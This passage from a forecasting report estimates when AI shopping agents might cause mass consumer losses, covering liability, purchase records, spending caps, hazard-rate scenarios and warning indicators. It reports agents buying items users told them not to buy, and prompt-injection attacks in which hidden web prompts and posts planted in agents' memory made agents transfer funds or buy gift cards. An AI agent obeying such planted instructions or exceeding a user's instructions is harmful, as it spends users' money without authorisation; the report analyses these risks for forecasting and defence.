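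Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents moved that money to better accounts, the banks might have to pay 3% on it, which would cost them $47 billion a year. Several of the banks are also building their own assistants (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*). Both motives would lead banks to restrict outside agents even if the liability question were settled, though neither makes their concern about liability insincere.

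Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, another large bank, told the press that AI developers should bear the losses. At The Clearing House's annual conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney took the same view of software that exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. A good economic argument for this is that developers can test updates more carefully and fix faulty ones, whereas a bank sees the charge but not the instruction. The case is weaker when the user's request was vague, because a developer that had to pay for every disappointing purchase would pass the cost on to all its users, including those who gave careful instructions.

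State officials may settle part of the dispute. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting AI agent losses to customers. According to Albu, federal officials have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

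American Express has gone furthest in the customer's favour. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* quotes an Amex representative: "We're standing behind the agents." Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* reports that the guarantee, Amex Agent Purchase Protection, launched with ACE, a system that lets agents pay with Amex cards and checks that purchases match what the user intended. A purchase made outside ACE may therefore not qualify, for example if a customer's agent pays with a single-use number from another wallet, so that the shop never charges an Amex card. A precise request should also be easier to enforce than a vague one, because Amex needs something to compare the purchase with.

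Other companies mostly promise control over purchases and evidence for disputes. Meta and OpenAI have approval steps, and Visa plans spending caps with OpenAI. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system records what the user wanted and reveals only the details needed to settle a dispute. These measures may prevent a mistake or help explain one, but they don't commit anyone to refunding the $218, and Link's terms leave that loss with the user.

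### What a signed record can prove

The signed carts in Google's protocol, AP2, belong to a longer series of records, one for each stage of a purchase.

| Stage | Who signs | What the record proves |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets limits for a later purchase (standing orders only) | The user | What the agent was allowed to buy |
| The shop completes the checkout | The shop | The items, price and terms it offered |
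| The user approves the checkout, or the agent accepts it within the user's limits | The user or the agent | Which cart was approved |
| The agent presents the payment authorisation | The user or the agent | The amount and the shop that the payment company could pay |

In a dispute, an investigator compares the records in order. If the shop signed a checkout for a blue shirt and sent a white one, the shop is at fault. If the user's limits were "blue, under €250" and the agent accepted a white shirt, the agent broke its instructions, and the shop may also have failed to check them. If a purchase has no valid approval, the customer has good evidence that nobody authorised it.

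The records make things worse for the user who overlooked the colour, because they prove that he or she saw a signed checkout for a white shirt and approved it. American law requires the bank to prove authorisation, and the bank can use AP2's records to do so. Better records therefore help customers when somebody changed or invented an order, but they help banks and shops when the agent chose badly and the user missed it.

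Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, describes a case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. These ordinary records are all accurate, but they cannot resolve the case because none of them connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a general permission the user granted weeks earlier, and the shop had no way to know about the newer restriction.

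Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user, the agent and the task, and that other systems check it before each action. A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the government's standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify delegated authority. But it does not expressly require a chain of evidence spanning the shop, the provider and the payment company.

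Even a complete chain would only establish what happened. Whether the bank, the shop, the developer or the user pays then depends on consumer law, the card network's rules and the contracts between them. If AP2 proved that an agent misread its instructions, the user might still have to pay because they had accepted terms like Link's.

### Caps and single-use card numbers

Spending caps reduce what an agent can lose but don't change who bears the loss. The trading app Robinhood keeps an AI agent's money in a separate account, lets customers set hard spending limits and provides a button to shut the agent off, but the customer assumes "all risk" for the agent's orders, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Kiplinger suggests a similar arrangement for shopping, a separate bank account with a small balance.

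A spending limit also has to be low to catch ordinary mistakes. A $250 limit would have allowed the $218 shirt. A daily limit of $250 would block a second order for the same shirt that day, but a per-purchase limit of $250 would not.

A single-use card number stops a thief from using it after the purchase and a shop from quietly adding a second charge, but it doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong item. Shops normally send refunds to the card number they charged, so the money has to go back through the company that issued the number. In a large incident, that company would have to match thousands of refunds to the right customers, perhaps while fixing a fault in its own system.

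### When thousands of disputes arrive together

Suppose a faulty update causes 100,000 wrong orders in a week, enough for a mass-loss event, and half of the buyers complain to their banks. At 15 minutes each, the complaints would take 12,500 hours to handle, or about a month's work for 78 people. American banks could easily handle that much work, but the complaints would be scattered across many banks, shops and agent providers. Because the customers had apparently approved the orders, each bank could correctly apply its rules and reject nearly all of its share without noticing a common cause.

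The harm could be more serious for a single small retailer. If it received 5,000 of the orders, it would owe $1.09 million in refunds and have a warehouse full of returned shirts. It might tighten its return policy just when customers needed to send shirts back, or go out of business. When a shop fails, the company that processes its card payments normally has to cover the remaining chargebacks, so firms like Stripe and Adyen would bear some of the loss.

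Guarantees are also vulnerable because the errors are correlated. If a company covers a million orders and 1.5% are wrong, it can expect claims of about $3.3 million. If a shared fault makes every cart wrong and users miss 30% of the mistakes, claims rise to $65 million. A company that priced its guarantee for ordinary years would probably limit it after one such event, or exclude large failures in advance, as insurers often do with floods and wars.

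A single customer can rarely prove that an agent misread a page, but 100,000 identical mistakes from a shared fault are convincing evidence. If the provider admits the fault, it can use its logs to refund everyone without waiting for claims. This matters a lot because many people never claim small sums, as Apple's refund offer to parents showed. But a provider whose terms put the risk on users has little financial reason to admit a fault, except to avoid losing customers.

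### How much shoppers would not get back

The table follows 1,000 wrong orders of ordinary goods, worth $218 each, through the five ways of recovering money. In the generous case, shops offer free returns, and the agent's provider admits the fault and pays most of the remaining losses. In the strict case, returns cost $15 and nobody admits anything. The figures are assumptions, because no public data show how often people recover money after an agent's mistake.

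| Outcome | Generous case | Strict case |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled before shipping | 150 | 50 |
| Returned to the shop | 600 | 380 |
| Chargeback succeeds | 50 | 30 |
| Bank reimburses under consumer law | 20 | 0 |
| Provider's guarantee pays | 110 | 0 |
| Never recovered | 70 | 540 |
| Share of money lost for good, with postage | 7% | 57% |

For 100,000 wrong orders, the permanent loss would be about $1.5 million in the generous case and $12.3 million in the strict one, out of $21.8 million. Most of the difference comes from returns and the guarantee. The success rate of chargebacks has little effect because so few wrong orders qualify.

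For ordinary goods bought in the United States in late 2026, about 30% seems a reasonable guess. Many large shops have lenient return policies, but few customers could use a guarantee, and some would keep an unwanted $30 item rather than go to the post office. In Britain and the EU, where most buyers can return goods without the shop's agreement, 20% is more likely.

Two kinds of fault fall well outside these figures. The unrecovered share in the strict case rises to 92% if buyers can't return the purchase, as with many hotel rooms and tickets. It could fall below 5% if a wallet charges every customer twice, because the wallet's own records show the error and one company can reverse all the charges together.

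Refunds also affect whether anyone finds out about a mass loss. If shops took back 100,000 shirts, few customers would have a reason to complain to a regulator, and the returns would look like normal returns after a busy sale. Customers who lost the whole $218 would complain, so the same fault would be discovered sooner if refund rules were strict.

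## When the first mass losses are likely

By early December 2026 no reported fault in a shopping agent had cost 10,000 or more people money, so there is no trend to extend. A forecast has to combine how many orders agents place, how large one provider is, how many of its orders go wrong together and how long a fault lasts. The model below is this report's own estimate. Its two loss formulas are simple arithmetic, but the yearly rates that follow are judgements, which readers can replace with their own to recalculate the results.

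### Errors would need millions of orders

For losses caused by agents' mistakes:

loss = agent orders during the fault × provider's share × share of its orders that go wrong × order value

The third factor includes only mistakes that users miss. At Forter's average of $218, about 229,000 wrong orders would add up to a loss of $50 million. Suppose a provider with half the market gets 5% of its orders wrong for two days. One in 40 orders across all agents would then be wrong, so agents would have to place about 9.2 million orders in those two days to reach that loss.

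Agents fell far short of that in 2026. The $20 million that Stripe recorded over the holiday weekend, according to Landymore, works out to about 46,000 orders in two days, 1/200 of the number required. FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion* puts all of Stripe's transactions over the 2025 holiday weekend at 578 million. To reach the required number, agents would have to place about 3% as many orders as Stripe handled in total on two of its busiest days.

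The other threshold, 100,000 consumers, is easier to reach. With the same fault and one order per person, agents would have to place 4 million orders, or 2 million a day for two days. If agents reach 1% of US online orders in Cyber Week 2027, they will place about a million a day, so the fault would have to last four days.

Figures that Stripe published on December 8 make the gap in 2026 look slightly wider. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) gives an average agent order of $248 from Black Friday to Sunday. At that average, $20 million would be about 81,000 orders. The article also reports that 31% of the people who used an agent over the holiday weekend bought at least twice, so those orders would have come from at most about 62,000 people.

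### Theft would need 50,000 people

For losses caused by an attack, the number of orders matters less than the number of people whose agents can pay:

loss = users with linked payment accounts × share reached × loss per person

With 2 million linked accounts, an attack that took $1,000 from each of 2.5% of them would cost 50,000 people a total of $50 million. An attacker who took only $20 from each account would need to reach 5% of them, because 100,000 victims count as large-scale harm regardless of the amount lost.

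The 2 million linked accounts are an assumption, which implies that about one in five people who had set up Muse by October also connected a way to pay. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that more than 4 million people used it in some way each week. The true number of linked accounts could be much lower, since there were so few buyers over the holiday weekend. If it were 500,000, the attacker would have to reach 10% of them.

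At today's volumes, theft can cause mass losses before error does, because an ordinary error affects only purchases that people are already making. Agents placed about 20,000 orders a day through Stripe over the holiday weekend, while an attack could reach any of the 2 million linked accounts, including those whose owners had no plans to shop. An attacker can also choose the amount. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*, some agent purchases that weekend topped $10,000, so $1,000 is not an implausible sum. Spending limits can also change. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, Meta had Stripe raise credit limits in Muse's first week because demand was higher than expected.

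An attacker's main obstacle is getting users to approve payments. If users must confirm each payment and 5% confirm an unrequested $1,000 purchase, the attack would have to reach a million people, half of all linked accounts, to get 50,000 victims. A serious theft therefore probably requires agents that spend from a preapproved budget, or a flaw that lets an agent skip confirmation.

Some people have already given their agents access that bypasses such steps. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that major US banks were finding outside agents inside customers' accounts, often because the customers had shared their passwords. An attacker who hijacked an agent with a bank password could take much more than $1,000. A direct transfer to the attacker would not count as a loss from delegated spending, because it is not a purchase, but money spent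 on gift cards that the attacker made the agent buy would count.

Small attacks of this kind have happened. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies such manipulation as harm that has occurred and not just a hazard, though an AI generated the classification. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found 500 posts containing instructions planted to make agents transfer funds, and Tech Policy Press reports that people lost money.

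Some of the Moltbook posts planted instructions in agents' memory to activate later. Few web pages attract enough agents in a month for a mass attack, but an attacker who delays activation could plant instructions in agents for half a year and then trigger all the purchases in one week.

Fake shops are a less likely source of a sudden loss. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported in November that AI bots were steering shoppers to sites built by scammers. But losses to many small, separate scammers would not come from a shared fault, however large the total.

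### From a yearly rate to a date

A hazard rate, written λ(t), is the chance per year that an event happens at time t if it has not happened yet. The probability that it happens by a date T is:

P(by T) = 1 − exp(−∫λ dt)

The integral adds up the rate from the starting date, January 2027, to T. The model keeps the rate constant within each calendar year, so the integral is the sum of the yearly rates. If the rate is 0.1 a year for four years, the sum is 0.4 and the probability is 33%. Adding 10% four times would give 40%, which is too high because it doesn't account for the chance that the event has already happened.

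The rates depend on how much agents buy and how much of it people still check. Both could develop in very different ways, so the table gives three scenarios. Order percentages are shares of US online orders at the end of each year.

| Scenario | Weight | Agents' share of orders in 2027, 2028 and 2030 | Approval | Hazard rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35% | 0.4%, 0.6%, 1.5% | Users approve nearly every order | A quarter of the middle rates |
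| Middle | 45% | 1%, 3%, 8% | A third of orders skip approval by 2030 | As listed below |
| Fast | 20% | 3%, 10%, 25% | Most orders skip approval by 2029 | 2.5 times the middle rates |

Stripe's data give some support to the fast scenario. FinWave Japan reports that agents' spending through Link peaked at 115 times its September 1 level, a pace of more than $1 billion a year, and that 56% of people who bought something through an agent for the first time made a second purchase. But growth slowed in late November. Spending doubled about every 12 days until mid-November, when it reached about 80 times the September level, then rose by less than half over the next two weeks, even though they included Black Friday. The fast scenario requires agents' orders to keep doubling about every 48 days until the end of 2027, as they did on Forter's network over the past year, but without another launch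 like Muse's.

Other signs point to slower growth. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, said that AI agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). If agents' share of orders started at one in 6,150 and grew 3.3-fold every year, it would be 0.05% at the end of 2027, well below the slow scenario, but would pass that scenario by the end of 2030, at 1.9%. In September, as Muse was launching, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said people were adopting AI for shopping but not yet for paying (PYMNTS, 2026, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*).

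### Rates for each form of harm

These are the yearly hazard rates in the middle scenario.

| Form of harm | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-loss event caused by an error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Mass-loss event caused by an attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Slow accumulation | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Market-wide incident | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The error rates are based on the assumption that once every four years a large provider has a fault that makes at least 5% of its orders go wrong unnoticed. The chance that such a fault affects 100,000 people before the provider stops it rises from 8% in 2027 to 44% in 2030. In 2027, only an unusually bad fault, or one during the Christmas season, could affect that many. If agents placed 8% of orders, they would place about 8 million a day in Cyber Week. If one provider handled half of those, a fault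 that spoiled 5% of its orders would affect 100,000 people in half a day. Agents place fewer orders on ordinary days, which is one reason the chance stays below 50%. On Black Friday 2026, for example, they placed 71% more orders through Link than on the Friday before.

The attack rates assume one serious criminal campaign a year, which has a 3% chance of reaching either threshold in 2027 and a 7% chance in 2030. They rise more slowly than the error rates because defences should improve as the number of linked accounts grows. Newer AI models already resist planted instructions much better than those of 2024 and 2025 did. In the forecasting model, theft is the more likely cause of a mass-loss event in 2027, theft and error are equally likely in 2028, and error is more likely from 2029.

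Slow accumulation has the highest rates because it can include losses from up to two years of orders. If agents average 150,000 orders a day in 2027, a provider with half of them will handle about 27 million over the year. A shared fault that spoiled one order in 270 would affect 100,000 people, and nobody would notice a fault that small in the daily figures. A subscription that agents renew by mistake would need only 100,000 subscribers to affect as many people.

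The rates for a market-wide incident mostly reflect limited releases, such as trainers or concert tickets, which agents could buy out even if they did only a tiny share of all shopping. A leading brand is much less likely to sell out, and that possibility adds almost nothing to the rates. The rates start low because most agents still ask the user before each purchase.

### Probabilities to the end of 2030

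The estimated probability of an error by the end of 2028 is 7%, a weighted average of three scenarios. In the middle scenario, the rates add up to 0.07, which gives a probability of 6.8%. The slow scenario uses a quarter of that sum, which gives 1.7%, and the fast scenario uses 2.5 times the sum, which gives 16%. The weights are 35% for the slow scenario, 45% for the middle one and 20% for the fast one.

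A harm can also happen but not be proven within the two years the resolution criteria allow. The last column assumes that proof arrives in time for 70% of mass-loss events, 30% of slow accumulations and 20% of market-wide incidents. The 30% figure is based on the long delays over in-app purchases and Fortnite. Market-wide incidents have the lowest figure because few shops could separate agents' orders from everyone else's.

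| Form of harm | Happens by end of 2027 | Happens by end of 2028 | Happens by end of 2030 | Happens by end of 2030 and is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-loss event caused by an error | 2% | 7% | 22% | 16% |
| Mass-loss event caused by an attack | 3% | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Mass-loss event of either kind | 5% | 14% | 35% | 27% |
| Slow accumulation | 4% | 13% | 32% | 12% |
| Market-wide incident | 3% | 10% | 28% | 7% |
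| Any of these | 11% | 31% | 60% | 37% |

The probability of a confirmed harm of any form is 5% by the end of 2027 and 15% by the end of 2028. If the 2030 rates stayed the same after that year, the probability would pass 50% in the second half of 2032.

The combined rows assume that, within a scenario, one form of harm does not make another more or less likely. But a large theft in 2027 would probably lead providers to tighten their controls, which might prevent a later error. It could also lead investigators to look for slow losses they would otherwise have missed.

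The 35% probability of a mass-loss event is higher than the history of payments alone justifies, because one faulty update can reach all of an agent's customers at once. If a reader trusts that history more and halves the error and attack rates, the probability falls to 20%. The 32% probability of slow accumulation is near the bottom of the 30% to 60% range that the same history suggests for large losses eventually, which seems right because the forecast covers only four years.

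### What moves the result most

The error formula multiplies its inputs to get the number of victims, so doubling any one input doubles the result. An input therefore matters more the further it could be from its assumed value. The table changes one input at a time while holding the number of people affected at 100,000. With the starting values, all agents together must place 2 million orders a day for a fault to affect that many people.

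| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Agent orders needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the provider's orders that go wrong | 5% | 1% to 100% | 10 million to 100,000 |
| Length of the fault | 2 days | 6 hours to 14 days | 16 million to 290,000 |
| Provider's share of the market | 50% | 20% to 78% | 5 million to 1.3 million |

The share of orders that go wrong has the widest range, and it depends largely on user approval. Suppose an update puts a mistake in every cart. If users have to approve each order and miss 30% of the mistakes, agents must place about 330,000 orders a day for the fault to reach 100,000 people in two days. If users miss only 5%, agents must place 2 million a day. Without approval, they need to place 100,000 a day, only four or five times the number placed by agents through Stripe on an average day of the 2026 holiday weekend.

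A provider's market share matters less, because even a complete monopoly would only halve the number of orders needed. The relevant provider may be a payment company. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that about 200 agents were paying through Stripe's Link by October, up from about 70 in September. Yang, in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, describes Stripe as a leader in how agents pay. The 78% at the top of the table's range is Link's largest possible share of agents' orders on Forter's network.

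Order value has no effect on the count of victims and matters only for expensive purchases such as travel.

The scenarios have a much larger effect on the final probability than any single rate does.

| Change to the model | Probability of a confirmed harm by end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Slow scenario is certain | 12% |
| Middle scenario is certain | 41% |
| Fast scenario is certain | 73% |
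| Serious faults are twice as common | 45% |
| Attacks are twice as likely to succeed | 44% |
| Twice as many slow accumulations are confirmed | 43% |

The scenarios combine the number of orders with the share that nobody checks. These usually rise together, but they don't have to. If agents handled a tenth of online shopping and users approved every cart, the rates would be closer to those of the middle scenario than the fast one, because most users would catch a typical fault at the approval screen.

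### Early, late or never

One argument for expecting a mass loss in 2027 is that Muse already has far more users than buyers. An attack, or a fault that made the agent buy things unasked, could affect users who have never bought anything through it. Companies that earn fees on agents' purchases also have a reason to loosen the limits.

An error would be most dangerous during Cyber Week 2027, when orders peak and many buyers are new to agents. FinWave Japan reports that 41% of the people who used an agent over the 2026 holiday weekend were doing so for the first time. New users may not know what a normal approval request looks like or where to check past orders. A theft could happen at any time, but if the lag matches the median for earlier payment technologies, the first wave of complaints would also come in November 2027.

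The main argument for a later date is volume. For a two-day fault affecting 5% of orders to reach 100,000 people, agents would need to place about 87 times as many orders a day as they placed through Stripe on an average day of the holiday weekend. That requires between six and seven doublings, which would take until October 2027 at one doubling every 48 days, or until April 2028 at the 77-day pace from before Muse. Ordinary days would reach that volume later. Wahba called the 2026 season "more dress rehearsal than debut". Big providers can also react quickly once they recognise a problem, as Meta did when it fixed the flaw in Muse's Mac app within a day. A fault that lasts six hours instead of two days would need eight times as many orders a day to reach the same number of people.

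Proof could also come too late. If the lag between complaints and official action matches the median in the earlier payment cases, a harm that begins in 2028 might have no official finding until 2031.

Such an event may well never happen, as none has with British contactless cards. Agents could also avoid one if wallets adopted limits that cover all users together. Payment companies have strong reasons to add such limits because they bear part of the loss when a shop fails, and they can already see every charge. Shoppers may also never give agents enough control for a large fault to matter. In the slow scenario, where shoppers keep approving nearly every purchase themselves, the chance of no confirmed harm by the end of 2030 is 88%.

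This argument is weakest on timing. Exchanges began to pause individual stocks only after the crash of 2010, and Amazon was slow to act on children's purchases even after its employees had noticed the problem. Controls that cover all users together are therefore more likely to come soon after the first large loss than before it, so the model's probability for "never" is lower than the contactless precedent alone would suggest.

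### Published forecasts

The closest published forecasts cover adoption or other kinds of AI harm. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* explains a 2025 prediction from that annual review that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases completed by agents, and that spending on advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. No retailer had reported such a share by the time of the article and, according to the article, retailers have every incentive to blur the line between these purchases and AI-influenced sales. In the middle scenario, agents pass 5% of all US online orders around 2029, but one retailer that worked closely with agents could reach that share a year or two earlier.

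Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has several questions that touch on losses from AI.

| Question | What has to happen | Traders' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI scammer | Before 2030, an AI cheats someone out of at least $500 without explicit instructions to do so | 60% in May 2025 |
| Loss of control | In 2026, an AI that its operators cannot control directly causes more than $100 million in damage | Not listed |
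| Impersonation | In 2026, Fortune 500 companies report at least $50 million in losses to AI impersonation on social media | 79% in February 2026 |

The first, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, requires only one victim, so the 60% is compatible with a much lower probability of a mass loss. But it also requires that the AI intend to deceive, so an agent that bought 100,000 unwanted jackets by mistake would not count.

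A fault in a shopping agent could cost $100 million if the agent made 460,000 ordinary purchases that nobody wanted, and it would need no autonomy beyond what its users had given it. On the question about loss of control, a trader on Manifold argued that an incident this costly would require an AI autonomous enough to install itself permanently on unsecured servers, but shopping agents are an exception. It is debatable whether such a fault would count as loss of control, because the provider could switch the agent off at any time.

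The impersonation question on Manifold has the same $50 million threshold as a mass-loss event, and its 79% probability is far above the 5% given here for 2027. But it covers companies' losses from fraud that people commit using AI, and its total can combine separate cases from a whole year without a shared cause. Very few traders had bet on the question, so its price is weak evidence even about impersonation fraud.

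Banks have published warnings without probabilities. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports their concern that agents could expose card details, which is relevant to how an attack might happen. The liability warnings covered in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) are better evidence of who banks want to pay for a mass loss than of how soon they expect one.

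## Which measurements would give early warning

The forecast puts the chance of a confirmed harm by the end of 2030 at 37%, and new evidence should change that figure. Each of the ten indicators below corresponds to one input of the forecast. The levels and warning times are judgements. Each warning time runs from the moment an indicator reaches its level to a likely mass loss.

| Indicator | Input | Who publishes it, and how often | Latest value | Level that should raise the forecast | Warning |
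|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of online orders | Number of orders | Payment and fraud-screening companies, mainly in the holiday season | About one in 6,150 | 1% before September 2027 | 3 to 12 months |
| Largest agent's share of agent orders | Provider's share | Forter, weekly in the holiday season | 53% | 75% | 1 to 6 months |
| Orders paid without a confirmation step | Mistakes that users miss | No regular figure; providers announce changes | Probably close to zero | 10% before 2028 | 3 to 12 months |
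| Default spending limits | Loss per person | Wallets' help pages, when terms change | No common default | $500 or more without approval | 1 to 12 months |
| Cancellations and returns of one agent's orders | Share of orders that go wrong | No regular figure; shops hold the data | Not public | Twice the rate of other agents in a week | Days |
| Chargebacks on one agent's orders | Share of orders that go wrong | No regular figure; wallets and banks hold the data | Not public | Twice the usual rate in a month | None for a short fault, months for slow accumulation |
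| Successful prompt injections on released agents | Share of accounts an attack reaches | AI developers and researchers, irregularly | From almost none to every payment, depending on the model, in a 2025 simulation | 5% on an agent that pays without approval | Days to months |
| Complaints to consumer agencies | Rate of slow accumulation | CFPB and FTC, at different intervals | No official count for agents | 100 similar complaints about one agent in a month | 3 to 18 months |
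| Incidents with 10,000 victims | Frequency of serious faults | Companies, regulators and the press, when one happens | None reported by early December 2026 | One | 6 to 24 months |
| Liability terms and guarantees | Who absorbs the loss | Banks and card companies, when terms change | Wells Fargo treats agents' actions as authorised; Amex covers some mistakes | Amex narrows its guarantee | 1 to 6 months |

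The level for complaints assumes that one victim in a hundred writes to an agency, so 100 complaints would mean about 10,000 victims. The last row is useful because American Express sees the claims made under its guarantee for registered agents. Its management called the guarantee an "industry-first commitment", according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*. If the company cut the guarantee back, the most likely reason would be claims that outsiders had not yet heard about.

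### Approvals, disputes and the first 10,000 victims

The share of orders that nobody approves is the most informative indicator before anything has gone wrong. Meta's Muse places about half of agents' orders, so if Meta turned off the approval step by default, a single update could raise that share from near zero to about half. Users who weren't shopping could then also be charged for things they never requested.

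Surveys are a poor substitute for this number. *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) reports a finding by the fraud-screening company Riskified that 16% of consumers are comfortable with an agent spending their money autonomously. But most people leave default settings alone, so a provider's choice of default probably matters more than what its users say they would accept.

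Cancellations, returns and chargebacks are the only indicators in the table that could reveal a fault while it is still spreading. Cancellations can arrive within hours and returns within a week or two. Chargebacks often take longer, so for a fault that lasts two days, they would mostly help count the victims afterward. They are much more useful for catching an agent that keeps renewing a subscription.

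One agent's rate means little without a comparison. Pincovski reports that on the payments platform Spreedly, declines for suspected fraud averaged 31% more per day over the 2025 Black Friday weekend than on a typical November day, while payment attempts rose 20%. Suspected-fraud declines per attempt therefore rose about 9% because of the holidays. Comparing an agent with other agents at the same shops in the same week removes most of this effect.

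Forecasters should also count the disputes that customers file rather than the disputes they win. In November Shopify began giving its merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Merchants may now win more of these disputes even if agents make as many mistakes as before. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's newsletter, describes higher chargeback rates on agent checkouts "in several categories", which is too vague to serve as a baseline.

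A single incident with 10,000 victims should change the forecast more than anything else in the table. The forecast gives weights of 35%, 45% and 20% to its slow, middle and fast scenarios, in which serious harms occur at 0.25, 1 and 2.5 times the middle rate. If smaller incidents follow the same pattern, one in 2027 would make the fast scenario much more likely. Multiplying each weight by its rate and rescaling to 100% gives new weights of 8%, 43% and 48%. The probability of a confirmed harm by the end of 2030 would then rise from 37% to about 54%. It would rise less if the incident led providers to add limits that cover all their users together.

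### What the card networks can see

Card networks can tag agents' payments, but only if the agents register or use special credentials. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires every agent to register and passes its identity through the transaction, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Mastercard advertises "full visibility and control" for card-issuing banks. In June, Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, and substitute card numbers that carry more data on who is paying. Visa also added agent identification to ChatGPT's checkout that month, according to CoinGecko.

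The networks' general message formats are changing too. *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a list from the card-issuing software company Marqeta, includes new Mastercard codes, due in October, for identifying the programs behind digital commerce transactions. The description doesn't mention AI agents. Another change, due in November, was to show issuers more clearly which third parties are involved when a customer pays with a substitute number.

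Much of this may not apply to Muse, because it is unclear whether the customer's bank receives an agent tag when Muse pays with one of Link's single-use card numbers. Stripe, which runs Link, is better placed than the networks to measure Muse's errors.

A tag also can't show whether the agent bought the right thing. In an example from TinyFish, a vendor, an agent told to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the agent stays within the limit and the merchant processes the payment correctly. Visa's rules require a record of the cardholder's payment instructions and require order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, but they don't require a record of how the agent interpreted the request.

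Ordinary dispute statistics would hide even a serious fault unless they were broken down by agent. Visa monitors the ratio of fraud reports plus disputes to settled transactions. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* describes a tool that shows merchants this ratio by week and month, with filters for the name on the customer's statement and for the merchant's bank. According to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide*, merchants with a ratio of 0.5% or more can face fines if their bank breaches Visa's limits.

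Suppose a shop has a dispute ratio of 0.5% and agents place 1% of its orders. If the ratio for agents' orders doubles to 1%, the shop's overall ratio rises only to 0.505%. If agents place one order in 6,150, the overall ratio would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points even if customers disputed every agent order.

### Why shops lose the trail

Shops could fill part of this gap by comparing returns on orders placed by agents with returns on orders placed by people, but they often don't know which orders came from agents. Muse appears on networks as a Chrome browser, as Lagonsin reports, so a shop may count its visit as a person's.

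Even a retailer that recognises the agent may never see a sale. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper whose agent finds a new retailer but who then buys elsewhere. More than half of people who have moved their product research from Amazon to AI still buy from Amazon. In these cases, neither Amazon nor the retailer that supplied the information has a record of both the AI visit and the order it led to.

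Commerce protocols solve the identification problem but remove other information. Signifyd, another fraud-screening company, gives the example of a customer who normally compares several products for a few minutes before buying. When an agent buys through a protocol, the shop receives a finished order with no browsing history to check against the customer's habits. In a press release carried by AM 920 The Answer's *Global Study*, Riskified urged companies such as OpenAI to share the user's internet address, device details and behaviour with merchants. That would make faults easier to trace, but it would also give shops more personal data. Riskified sells the kind of screening that uses this data.

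Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth let an agent prove its identity by signing each request it sends to a site, and Forter recommends that shops recognise agents that use them. If the largest agents adopted one of these methods, shops could calculate return rates by agent without collecting more personal data about the user.

### Complaint files, incident databases and reporting duties

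Complaint databases are organised around the product or the type of fraud. The CFPB sorts complaints by financial product, such as credit cards, and by issue, such as a problem with a purchase on a statement. The FTC groups many reports about shops under online shopping. A complaint about an agent's wrong order would fit either scheme but would be mixed in with complaints about ordinary purchases. The CFPB also publishes some consumers' descriptions of what happened, so a forecaster can search them for an agent's name. This search will miss complaints that blame the shop and don't mention the agent.

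AI incident databases, such as the OECD's and the independent AI Incident Database, get most of their entries from the news. They will therefore rarely reveal a fault before journalists do, and a count of their entries measures press interest as well as harm. They can help a forecaster find old cases and check whether several reports describe the same event. A label for agents' purchases would make searching easier, but the databases would still depend on the news.

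Laws that require incident reports mostly target harms other than unwanted purchases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A hundred thousand unwanted purchases would be hard to classify as any of these. The EU's rules on financial companies' computer systems are more relevant, because one of their criteria for a major incident is that it affects more than 100,000 customers. These rules could cover a digital wallet that charged everyone twice, but probably not an agent that bought the wrong shirt, because the payment system would have worked as intended.

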